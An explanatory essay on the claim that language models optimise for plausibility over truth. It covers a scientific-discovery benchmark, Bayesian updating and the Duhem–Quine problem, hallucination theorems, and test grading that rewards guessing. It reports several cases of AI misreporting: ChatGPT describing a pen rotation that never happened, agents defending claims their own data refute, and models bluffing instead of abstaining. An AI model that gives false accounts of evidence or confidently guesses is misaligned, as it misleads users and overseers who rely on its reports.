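# Plausibility and truth in language models, and why models keep hypotheses that evidence contradicts

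## The claim, its source and the standard for judging it

Language models are programs that write text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them, and researchers now also use them to suggest hypotheses, plan experiments and interpret results. A common objection to that use is that the models optimise for plausibility, producing what sounds right whether or not it is true. Some critics go further and say that a model keeps a bad hypothesis even when an experiment fails, inventing an explanation for the failure instead.

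Researchers also raise the objection in the press. In May 2026, Dan Klein, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the company Scaled Cognition, told Axios that current systems are "plausibility engines", not truth engines (*AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*). N. M. Anoop Krishnan, a materials scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, told Science News that even when there is clear evidence against a line of investigation, the AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan" (*AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*).

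### The thread and the paper behind it

The version that combines all of these charges comes from a December 18, 2025 thread on X by an account named Alex Prompter. The thread promoted a paper "from Harvard and MIT" as the answer to whether language models can discover science or are only good at talking about it. Readers passed on the lesson that models optimise for plausibility, not truth.

The paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025), introduces a test called Scientific Discovery Evaluation (SDE). Harvard and MIT are among its 36 numbered affiliations, but the first is Deep Principle, a company in Hangzhou, China, where the two researchers who coordinated the work are based.

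SDE has two parts. For the first, panels of specialists in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics picked 43 tasks from their own research and assembled 1,125 questions about them. Models did worse on these than on ordinary science quizzes. The best model in each field answered 60% of the questions correctly in chemistry and physics, 71% in biology and 75% in materials science, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA-Diamond, a widely used set of graduate-level science questions. Scores also varied widely between tasks. GPT-5 scored 85% on planning how to synthesise a molecule and 23% on working out a molecule's structure from its magnetic resonance spectrum.

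Models from different companies also tended to fail on the same tasks. In chemistry and physics, the scores of any two of the four leading models had a correlation above 0.8 across tasks. All four made the same mistake on four of 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous crystals. Song and colleagues suggest that these shared weaknesses may come from similar training data and objectives. This conjecture about why models err alike is the closest thing in the paper to the slogan.

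The second part of SDE tested models on eight discovery projects. In each, a model proposed candidates, such as molecules or equations, a program scored them, and the model proposed more. Several results were good. Three models searched a space of 1.37 million metal complexes for the one with the highest polarisability (how easily an electric field distorts its electron cloud) and found it within 100 proposals. In a project to find the equations behind simulated physical systems, DeepSeek-R1 met a strict accuracy threshold on 59% of problems within the range of the training data, compared with 14% for PySR, a standard program for this task. Other projects went badly. The best language model planned valid synthesis routes for 60 of 100 hard target molecules, while the best conventional method did so for 83.

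These projects are a natural place to look for models that cling to bad hypotheses, but in most of them the surrounding software decides which hypotheses survive. In the molecule project, for example, a program ranked old and new candidates together after each round and kept the best 120, so a model could not hold on to a bad one. In the metal-complex project, every earlier candidate stayed in the prompt with its measured properties, so a model could have kept returning to poor ones. However, Song and colleagues report how good the best finds became, not how long a model stayed with a failing idea.

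The main text lists "strategically deciding when to branch or abandon a line of inquiry" among the abilities that the project framework can isolate, but neither it nor the long supplement measures whether models abandon hypotheses or assesses the explanations they offer for failed experiments. The instructions for one physics project required the model to return a string of ones and zeros with no explanation. The supplement's error tables cover problems such as invalid chemical notation and reactions missing from a database. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*, a news article about the same paper, discusses only the gap in scores.

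So the paper does not test the strongest charges that the thread attached to it. The charges may still be right, and other researchers have looked for the behaviour directly. The models in SDE are also no longer the newest, and the evidence since then is mixed. *AstaBench update spring 2026* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, reports that GPT-5.5 did well on coding, literature and data analysis but was weaker at carrying a discovery through from start to finish. In *GeneBench-Pro*, an OpenAI test of biological data analysis, some models noticed a warning sign in the data and still persisted with a plausible but wrong analysis. However, the Harvard Gazette (2026) reported that the theoretical physicist Andrew Strominger, who had been unimpressed by earlier versions of ChatGPT, took a hard problem to an in-house version at OpenAI and made a significant discovery with it. Language models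 can therefore contribute to discoveries, but this does not show that they handle contrary evidence well.

### How language models and agents work

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Software then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. A long answer takes many hundreds of these steps.

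The model acquires its probabilities in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses a very large body of existing text. At each position in the text, the training program computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average penalty. The formula has no term for whether the text is true. Truth affects the penalty only indirectly, because much of what people write is true and a model that encodes the facts predicts such text better.

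"Plausible" here means likely to be written or accepted in the context, whether or not it is true. Most plausible statements about familiar subjects are also true, which is why language models are useful. A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. The training text poses a further problem for research. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that this text leaves out much of what scientists know from practice and from failure.

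In post-training, the next stage, developers shape the model's answers by rewarding those that people prefer or by scoring answers automatically, for instance by checking a mathematical result. Klein's remark about plausibility engines is mainly about this stage. In his account, developers optimise for speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and task completion, none of which is the same as truth.

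Post-training can produce reasoning models, which learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps can greatly improve accuracy. Song and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3.1, a model built on the same pretrained base, on a task of checking a molecule against four numerical limits. Accuracy was 0.65 without the written reasoning and 1.00 with it. But better accuracy doesn't show that the steps reveal how the model reached its answer. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, points out in Science News that a model can write correct steps and then a wrong answer, and that models trained on nonsensical steps can still answer correctly.

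An agent is a language model that acts in a loop. Software called the scaffold gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model calls a tool, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the conversation, and the model generates its next step. In a chemistry task, the tool might be a simulated test for a particular ion, and the agent might call it a dozen times before naming the contents of an unknown solution. A trace is the full record of a run, including the agent's reasoning, actions and results. Researchers can use traces to see what an agent did with each result. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times and found evidence that went unused in 68% of the traces they annotated.

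A language model's "belief" here means a probability, either one the model states when asked or one its outputs imply. If a model gives the same answer in 90 of 100 repeated trials, for example, its outputs imply a belief of about 90%. Neither usage assumes that the model has an inner life. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) uses stated probabilities. Its agent assigns one to each hypothesis when proposing it and another after all the evidence is in, so a reader can plot one against the other. Stated probabilities can be unreliable, since a model may write "80%" just because people often do. One check is whether the model is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the claims to which it gives 80% turn out to be true.

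### Three claims in one slogan

An exchange described in Science News illustrates the popular complaint. A YouTuber known as FatherPhi asked ChatGPT what happens when someone holds a pen level with both hands and lets go of one end. ChatGPT predicted that the free end would pivot downward. On live video, FatherPhi then let go of one end, easily held the pen level with his other hand, and asked what had happened. ChatGPT replied, "I saw the pen rotate exactly as expected."

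Three different things may have gone wrong here, and they correspond to three claims that the slogan runs together:

- **The training claim:** training rewards plausible text, and plausible text is sometimes false. The prediction about the pen resembles many textbook passages about unsupported objects.
- **The updating claim:** models do not change their beliefs enough when evidence contradicts them. ChatGPT kept its prediction after the demonstration.
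- **The reporting claim:** models give false accounts of what happened. ChatGPT described a rotation that had not taken place.

The exchange is weak evidence for the claim. The chatbot could name the pen's colour and brand, so it could see the pen, but recognising an object is easier than following its movement. If the model never registered that the pen stayed level, it had no contrary evidence to update on, and the exchange shows only that it gave a false report.

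The training claim does not prove the other two, though it is often offered as proof. Plausible text includes passages in which a careful scientist sees a failed test and lowers her confidence. A model that predicts such passages well has learned something about how evidence should change a belief. Settling whether it has learned enough requires experiments on belief change, not just a description of the training formula.

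An agent can also update correctly on evidence and then misreport its results. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents that defend claims their own data contradict, describes an agent working on a problem in particle detection. The researchers had planted a false statement about electrons in its instructions. The agent checked the statement against the evidence and rejected it, but then chose a quantity to measure and defended the choice with three claims that its own numerical tables refute. Other agents describe the evidence correctly but don't update their answer. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers removed the data that supported an answer. In 35% of runs, the agents correctly stated that the remaining data could not decide the question, but 84% of those runs still gave the original answer.

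### Bayes' rule and the faulty instrument

To say that a model changes its mind too little, one needs to know how much it ought to change it. Probability theory supplies the usual standard. Bayes' rule has a convenient form in terms of odds, where odds of 4 to 1 mean a probability of 80%:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. A ratio above 1 favours the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 favours the rival, and a ratio of 1 favours neither.

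Suppose a chemist is 80% sure that a water sample contains a certain pollutant. There is a 10% chance that her instrument for detecting it is faulty. If the pollutant is present and the instrument works, the chance of seeing no signal is 5%. In every other case it is 90%. She runs the test and sees no signal.

If the pollutant is present, a null result can come about in two ways, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.135. If the pollutant is absent, the probability of a null result is 0.9. The likelihood ratio is 0.135 / 0.9 = 0.15, so the odds that the pollutant is present fall from 4:1 to 0.6:1, a probability of 37.5%. The chemist should now think the pollutant is probably absent, but she has no reason to dismiss the possibility that it is present.

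The same calculation also shows how probable her best excuse is, that the pollutant is there but the instrument was faulty. The table adds a second null result, from another instrument that she knows works.

| Possibility | Before any test | After one null result | After a second null result, from a working instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollutant present, first instrument working | 72% | 12.5% | 1% |
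| Pollutant present, first instrument faulty | 8% | 25% | 2% |
| Pollutant absent | 20% | 62.5% | 97% |

After the first null result, the excuse that the instrument failed is three times as probable as it was, so a chemist is right to start suspecting her instrument. But the excuse is still much less likely than the pollutant being absent, and if she wrote in her notebook that the instrument had failed, she would be reporting a 25% possibility as a fact. After the second null result, which a fault in the first instrument can't explain, the probability that the pollutant is present is about 3%.

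Her choice of next test matters as much as how far she lowers her confidence. She would learn little from repeating the test on the same suspect instrument. If any fault persists, another null result would lower the hypothesis's probability only from 37.5% to about 29%. She would learn far more from checking the instrument on a sample known to contain the pollutant. If the check shows that the instrument was faulty, the null result was uninformative and the probability returns to 80%. If it shows that the instrument was working, the probability falls to about 18%. This check is a discriminating experiment, meaning that its result depends on which rival explanation is true.

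It would also be a mistake under this standard for a chemist to throw out the hypothesis after the first null result, or for a model to abandon a well-supported answer at the first sign of disagreement.

### Which assumption to blame

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described a predicament like the chemist's in the early twentieth century. He observed that a hypothesis yields predictions only in combination with other assumptions, such as how the measuring instruments work. Philosophers call these auxiliary assumptions. When a prediction fails, the scientist learns that at least one member of the group is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed," as Duhem put it in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*.

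Duhem made this point about physics, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all knowledge. Quine argued that a person can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, by making large enough changes to other beliefs. For example, someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street but sees none could decide that they are on a different street or hallucinating. The difficulty of working out which belief is wrong after a failed prediction is therefore called the Duhem–Quine problem.

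It complicates a simple reading of Karl Popper, the philosopher who made refutation central to science. Popper argued that no number of successes can prove a general theory but one genuine counterexample can refute it, so scientists should look for tests their theories might fail. This is sound advice for choosing experiments, but it needs care as a rule for what to do after a failure, because the chemist's first null result is not yet a genuine counterexample. Popper was aware of this difficulty and objected to repairs that protect a theory by making it harder to test.

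Two episodes from astronomy show why no one can settle the matter by looking at the excuse alone. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also failed to fit the theory, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. They never found it, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained the orbit. The two excuses were much alike, since each involved an unseen planet and a place to look for it, but observation supported only the first.

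The philosopher Imre Lakatos built an account of science on cases like these. He described a research programme as a hard core of central claims surrounded by a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, which scientists adjust when predictions fail. He considered such adjustments normal and judged them by whether they led to new predictions that came true. He called a programme "degenerating" if it kept adding assumptions only to account for its latest failed prediction.

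The bad kind of adjustment is an ad hoc rescue, an untested assumption added after a failed test to save the hypothesis. Logic alone never forbids one. *Moving Too Fast*, a study of how ad hoc hypotheses arise, explains that changes to the auxiliary assumptions can always make a theory consistent with the evidence. The chemist's claim that "the instrument must have been faulty" is an ad hoc rescue until she tests the instrument on a known sample, which makes the claim an ordinary hypothesis that may turn out to be false.

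Bayes' rule partly answers the Duhem–Quine problem, because it divides the blame according to how secure each assumption was beforehand. If the chemist had started at 99%, one null result would have left her at about 94%, and she would have been right to look for the fault in the instrument. An astronomer in the 1840s, with more than a century of Newtonian successes behind him, was in roughly the same position. In *How to never be wrong*, the psychologist Samuel Gershman (2018) concludes that people who keep a belief after contrary evidence may be thinking wishfully, but that the same behaviour can follow from rational principles if auxiliary assumptions can take part of the blame.

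The answer is partial because it needs starting probabilities. Michael Strevens argued in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against anyone who thinks the problem has no solution, and he proposed a different one. In the example, someone who put the chance of a fault at 50% instead of 10% would end up at about 68% after the first null result, and Bayes' rule alone could not determine which starting figure was right.

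This limits what any test of a language model can show. When the experimenter fixes the probabilities in advance, as with draws from an urn of known contents, there is a correct answer, and the experimenter can measure how far the model's answer is from it. Open-ended research usually has no agreed figure, but an observer can still see whether the model's confidence moved in the right direction, whether the model tested its excuse, and whether it presented the excuse as a guess or as a finding. A trace in which an agent keeps its hypothesis after a single failed test is weak evidence of clinging. The evidence is much stronger if the agent blamed the instrument and never checked it, even though it could have.

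Human scientists would not pass every such test either. Gershman opens his review by observing that human beliefs are remarkably robust against disconfirmation, and in Peter Wason's classic number task, people mainly tested cases that fitted their own guess. The history of astronomy has an example of the double standard. When a calculation by Pierre-Simon Laplace appeared to show that Newton's theory explained a troublesome observation, scientists hailed it as a triumph. Later it emerged that Laplace had made a mathematical oversight and that the observation counted against the theory, and they treated the result as a minor embarrassment.

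## How training on text produces plausible errors

The claim that training favours plausible text starts from the pretraining penalty, which is −log p for each token, where p is the probability the model gives to the token the human author wrote. Each training step slightly raises p. The probabilities at each position add up to 1, so the alternatives become slightly less likely.

The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the penalty for the passage is the sum of the penalties for its tokens. Pretraining minimises the average penalty, which researchers call the cross-entropy loss:

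L(p̂) = average of −log p̂(x), over passages x from the training text

The loss is lowest when p̂(x), the probability the model assigns to passage x, equals the probability of x in the source of the training text, whether or not x is true.

Suppose 100 passages in the training text contain the words "From the Moon, the Great Wall of China is", and 80 continue with "visible", which is false, and 20 with "invisible". The table compares a model that reproduces these proportions with one that gives "invisible", the true continuation, a probability of 90%.

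| Next word | Share of passages | Penalty, model that reproduces the shares | Penalty, model that favours the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| "visible" (false) | 80% | 0.22 | 2.30 |
| "invisible" (true) | 20% | 1.61 | 0.11 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 1.86 |

The truthful model's average penalty is almost four times as high, so training would push it towards the 80/20 split. But the split depends on the context. If a passage opened with "Contrary to popular belief", most authors would then state the truth, so a good predictor would give the true continuation most of the probability.

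### Falsehoods copied from people

*TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced a set of questions to measure such errors, which it called "imitative falsehoods". The large models of the time were much less truthful than humans on it, and its creators thought building larger models was unlikely to solve the problem.

Later models do better, but they differ from earlier ones in more than size. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note that pretrained models may replicate errors in their training text, and that post-training reduces some of these, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. One likely reason is that the training text also contains corrections of well-known myths, so post-training can make a model favour a correction it has already learned.

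Language models still get obscure facts wrong. In April 2026 Nature published a revised version of the same work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). It tests four leading models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Judging by the scores, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered about 28% of the questions wrongly and OpenAI's GPT-5 about 44%.

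Many of these mistakes are probably not copied from the training text. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The training text is unlikely to have contained three different false birthdays for one computer scientist.

### Why error-free text still leads to errors

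Kalai and colleagues proved that pretraining would lead to errors even if every statement in the training text were true. Their proof links writing statements to the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. A test for the simpler task draws half its items from the training distribution, which contains only valid texts, and half at random from E. Any language model can take this test. It labels a text valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. The theorem is:

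err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the model labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays.
- δ compares how often two kinds of text have a probability above the 1/|E| threshold: the model's own output and the training text. It is the difference between the two shares.

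The last term, δ, is a weak measure of calibration. Kalai and colleagues compare it to checking whether a weather forecaster's average prediction of rain matches how often it rains. They also show why pretraining should make δ small. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a common factor and rescale the rest so that the total stays 1. Then δ is the size of the loss's slope when that factor is 1. If δ is not zero, some small change to the factor would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum.

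For example, suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date's probability falls just below it. The model therefore labels every date invalid. Its only mistake is the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No text lies above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

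The probabilities in this example express complete ignorance, but the sampled answer is a single date with no sign of doubt.

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the labelling mistakes are errors labelled valid. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|. The rate of generated errors in this region is therefore at least twice the rate of labelling mistakes there.

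Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid texts that the model classifies as invalid. Valid texts make up only half the test, so twice the rate of these mistakes equals the share of the training text that lies below the threshold. The share of the model's output below the threshold is the same to within δ. There are |V| valid texts, each with a probability of at most 1/|E| in this region, so they account for only a small part of that output, at most |V|/|E|, and the rest must be errors. Adding the results for the two regions gives the theorem.

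A calibrated model that cannot distinguish valid statements from invalid ones will generate invalid ones. When the two correction terms are small, it does so at a rate at least about twice its error rate in classifying statements as valid or invalid. The errors come from fitting a distribution of text with limited data. They do not depend on the model producing one word at a time, which Kalai and colleagues point out that human speakers also do.

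The theorem also helps predict which errors models will make. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so pretrained models seldom misspell words. Errors are more likely when a task has a pattern that the model represents badly, as in counting letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 across ten trials. Language models process such a word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out in its intermediate steps and correctly counted one D.

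### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays have no pattern to learn, since nothing else about a person reveals the date. For facts like this, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the singleton rate (sr), the share of statements in the training text whose subject appears exactly once, which one can count.

The idea goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing, who used the number of items seen once to estimate how much remained unseen. In a large sample of obituaries, for example, the more names that appear only once, the more likely the next obituary is to contain a new name.

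With a probability of at least 99%, a model trained on N such statements satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. Then sr is 20%. With 364 wrong dates per person, the second term is about 0.5%, and the third, which allows for chance in the sample, is about 1.5%. A perfectly calibrated model will therefore give a wrong date in at least 18% of its responses to new birthday questions of the same kind.

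A calibrated model can come close to this bound. Kalai and colleagues describe one that memorises every birthday in the training text and spreads its probability evenly over the dates for everyone else. In the example, its error rate would be at most about 20%.

This model has memorised the birthdays of people who appear once in the training text, so it makes mistakes only about people who never appear. The singleton rate matters because it estimates how often questions about those people will come up. Kalai and colleagues state the result more loosely, writing that a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% appear only once.

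Country capitals, by contrast, appear many times in any large body of text, so their singleton rate is about zero and the bound doesn't rule out a model that makes no errors. Pretrained models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that references to books and articles fit this pattern less well. Publications usually appear in several places, so their singleton rate should be low, but invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be poor representation, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

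### What the theorem leaves open

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors and, in the result on arbitrary facts, that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random. Real text contains errors, which would probably raise a model's error rate. More importantly, the bound constrains only models with a small δ. For example, a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. If the training text always states a date, this model's δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero.

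Kalai and colleagues describe a program that avoids hallucination by using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and saying "I don't know" to anything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. In *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, OpenAI also rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

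Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough, because the theorem already allows for them. A calibrated base model would express ignorance as often as the people who wrote its training text did, but those people were unsure about different things than the model is. An obituary writer knows the subject's birthday and states it, so a model that imitates obituaries will state a date too. Post-training could teach the model to abstain when it lacks the information, though Kalai and colleagues argue that common scoring methods discourage this.

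The result on arbitrary facts also has little bearing on how models treat experiments. It concerns questions that contain nothing to help determine the answer. When a model evaluates a hypothesis against an experiment, the experimental result is in its input, and the model could learn from other examples how such results bear on hypotheses.

### The claim that no program can avoid hallucination

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that every model a computer can run must hallucinate if people use it as a general problem solver. They define hallucination as a mismatch between a model's output and a "ground truth" function that gives the correct output for every input.

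*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives a short version of the proof. It lists all the models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then defines a ground truth that differs from h₀'s output on s₀, from h₁'s output on s₁, and so on. A program can compute this ground truth, but every model gets at least one input wrong. Making the models larger or training them differently does not help, because the list already includes the resulting models.

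The weakness of this argument is its choice of ground truth. The correct answer to s₇ is defined as something that h₇ does not output, whereas the facts of chemistry and geography do not depend on what a particular program outputs. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one, so the limit carries over. It does, but it shows only that any given model will fail on some conceivable task, not that it will fail on questions that people ask.

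Mohsin and colleagues also give an example that does not depend on an artificial ground truth. The halting problem asks whether a given computer program will eventually stop, and Turing proved that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Suppose a model always answered yes or no and made only finitely many mistakes. An algorithm could then store the corrections in a table, check the table first, and use the model for every other program. That algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the model must make infinitely many mistakes.

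But a model can be wrong on infinitely many possible questions and still rarely be wrong on the ones it receives. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the formal result but disputes its practical importance.

The claim is weaker still if a system can abstain. The proof about the halting problem requires the system to answer yes or no to every question. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that a system that abstains on every input never hallucinates, and recasts the limit as a trade-off between answering more questions and avoiding false answers. For some pairs of question sets, no program can say yes to every question in one set and to none in the other. The limit therefore forces a reliable system to leave some questions unanswered, but it does not force the system to state falsehoods.

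*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the impossibility result that models cannot rid themselves of hallucination and so need external aids, such as document retrieval and human intervention. These aids may well help, but the result is a poor argument for retrieval, because a model combined with a retrieval system is still a program and the same proof applies to it.

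That generality also makes the result weak support for the slogan about plausibility, because it would apply equally to a program that had never processed human text.

### Why prediction also rewards the truth

The main counterargument is that truth shapes much of what people write, so a model has to keep track of it to predict text well. A model predicting the last line of a worked calculation does best if it can do the calculation, because most published calculations are correct. Similarly, knowing the facts helps a model predict a table of boiling points or a report of an election result.

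In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) describe a less obvious incentive for models to tell true statements from false ones. They propose that true statements tend to appear near each other, as do false ones. A passage that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat, so a model that can recognise the first statement as false will predict the second better.

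They measured the incentive with an artificial language in which each passage names two subjects and gives an attribute for each. In some passages both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. A model that uses the first attribute to infer which kind of passage it is reading can predict the second one better. With many possible attributes, the gain reaches one bit, equivalent to doubling the probability of the right token, when half the passages are true. The gain is only about 0.08 bits when 99% are true.

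Small models trained on this language learned the distinction even at 99%, though late. They memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches of training examples, but their internal states began to separate true passages from false ones only after around 7,500. At about the same time, the models stopped predicting a correct second attribute after a false first one.

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for the pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. This is limited support, because the label marks events that did not happen according to the article, and accurate articles can also contain such events, for example a strike that was called off.

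The evidence from a real model is stronger. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates from layer to layer. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these numbers in Meta's Llama-3-8B to distinguish true from false statements about which languages people speak. In the middle and late layers, the classifier was over 95% accurate.

They then found that the probability of a statement's correct final word was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Next they computed the average difference between the model's internal states for true and false statements and added a multiple of it to the states at one layer. This tended to raise the probability of the correct word, even after false sentences. So the signal influences what the model writes, as well as being detectable by an outside observer.

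A language model contains information about which statements are true, but after false statements it becomes less likely to continue with true ones. Pretraining rewards this because the objective is to predict how the passage continues, not to correct it.

In these experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues also use "truth" narrowly, to mean consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. They note earlier findings that the truth signal can shift when a sentence contains a negation, and that a model's answers sometimes don't match it. Their artificial language shows one way such a signal can arise, but large models may acquire theirs differently.

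In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested what happens when the training text has no reliable majority. He trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of all the wrong ones that his error generator could produce. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution a probability of 50%.

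When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers) gave the correct solution 59% of the time. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, it did so 49% of the time, slightly below half because of differences in length. As consistent errors became more frequent, models preferred the false solution more often, in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions contained these errors and in 90% when 80% did.

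Krestnikov concludes that the training objective has no built-in "truth compass". The correct solution had an advantage over errors that the model could not predict, but usually not over a consistent false system. One exception was a false rule of a different design, against which the correct solution scored about 56%. His models had at most about 3 billion parameters, and he makes no claim about commercial ones. Real falsehoods also compete with a large body of connected knowledge, which isolated problems cannot reproduce. Still, the result helps explain why pretraining filters out scattered mistakes more easily than a coherent, widely repeated myth.

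Models also have signals of their own uncertainty. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could evaluate their own answers, as cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026). Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4, in which the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely match how often it is right. Müller and colleagues point out that such calibration is a property of the model's internal probabilities and is not automatically conveyed to the user.

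The theorem about pretraining errors links a base model's false birthdays to its calibration, but that calibration is also evidence that the model has information about the gaps in its knowledge. Anyone who could see the probabilities of all 365 dates would know at once that the model had no information about the correct date, but a reader can't tell this from a single sampled answer.

### What "optimises for plausibility" means in pretraining

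A diagram in the Nature paper by Kalai and colleagues labels next-word prediction "Optimizes plausibility, not correctness", which accurately describes the objective. Pretraining rewards a model for matching what people write in a given context. If a true statement and a false one are equally common in that context, the loss does not favor the true one.

Müller and colleagues cite an argument by Hicks and colleagues (2024) that "hallucination" is the wrong word, because a language model is indifferent to truth and does not misperceive anything. Indifference to truth accurately describes the loss function, but it is a less accurate description of what the model learns. A model can learn an internal distinction between true and false statements because the distinction helps it predict text. It then uses that distinction for prediction, which sometimes means continuing a falsehood.

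The plausible text to follow a failed experiment depends on whose writing the model is continuing. Pretraining can teach a model to write both excuses and revised estimates. The most likely next entry is another excuse in a notebook whose author has explained away every null result, but a revised estimate in one whose author checks her instruments and lowers her confidence when a test fails.

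## How grading and later training reward confident answers

A pretrained model can write either the careful notebook or the careless one. Post-training makes the rewarded kinds of answers more likely, and developers choose what to reward partly based on test scores. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for any other response, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer.

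### Why guessing pays

Right-or-wrong grading gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, it can expect 0.1 points from guessing and zero from abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this grading, whatever the test-taker believes, because at least one possible answer must have some chance of earning the point. They compare models to students who bluff in written exams, often with specific answers such as "September 30" where an honest student would write "sometime in autumn".

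They also examined ten popular benchmarks from four leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know", including SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. On that scale, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 because it is unhelpful, while a fair reply containing hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

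Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks affect models through developers, who use scores to choose data, algorithms and models. They tested a simple remedy for hallucination on four leading models using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%. But it also cut correct answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy.

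### Charging for wrong answers

Examiners have long discouraged guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. Some national exams in India do this, and the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such a penalty to mainstream benchmarks and stating it in each question. Each question would include a confidence target t and an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1−t) points.

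If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

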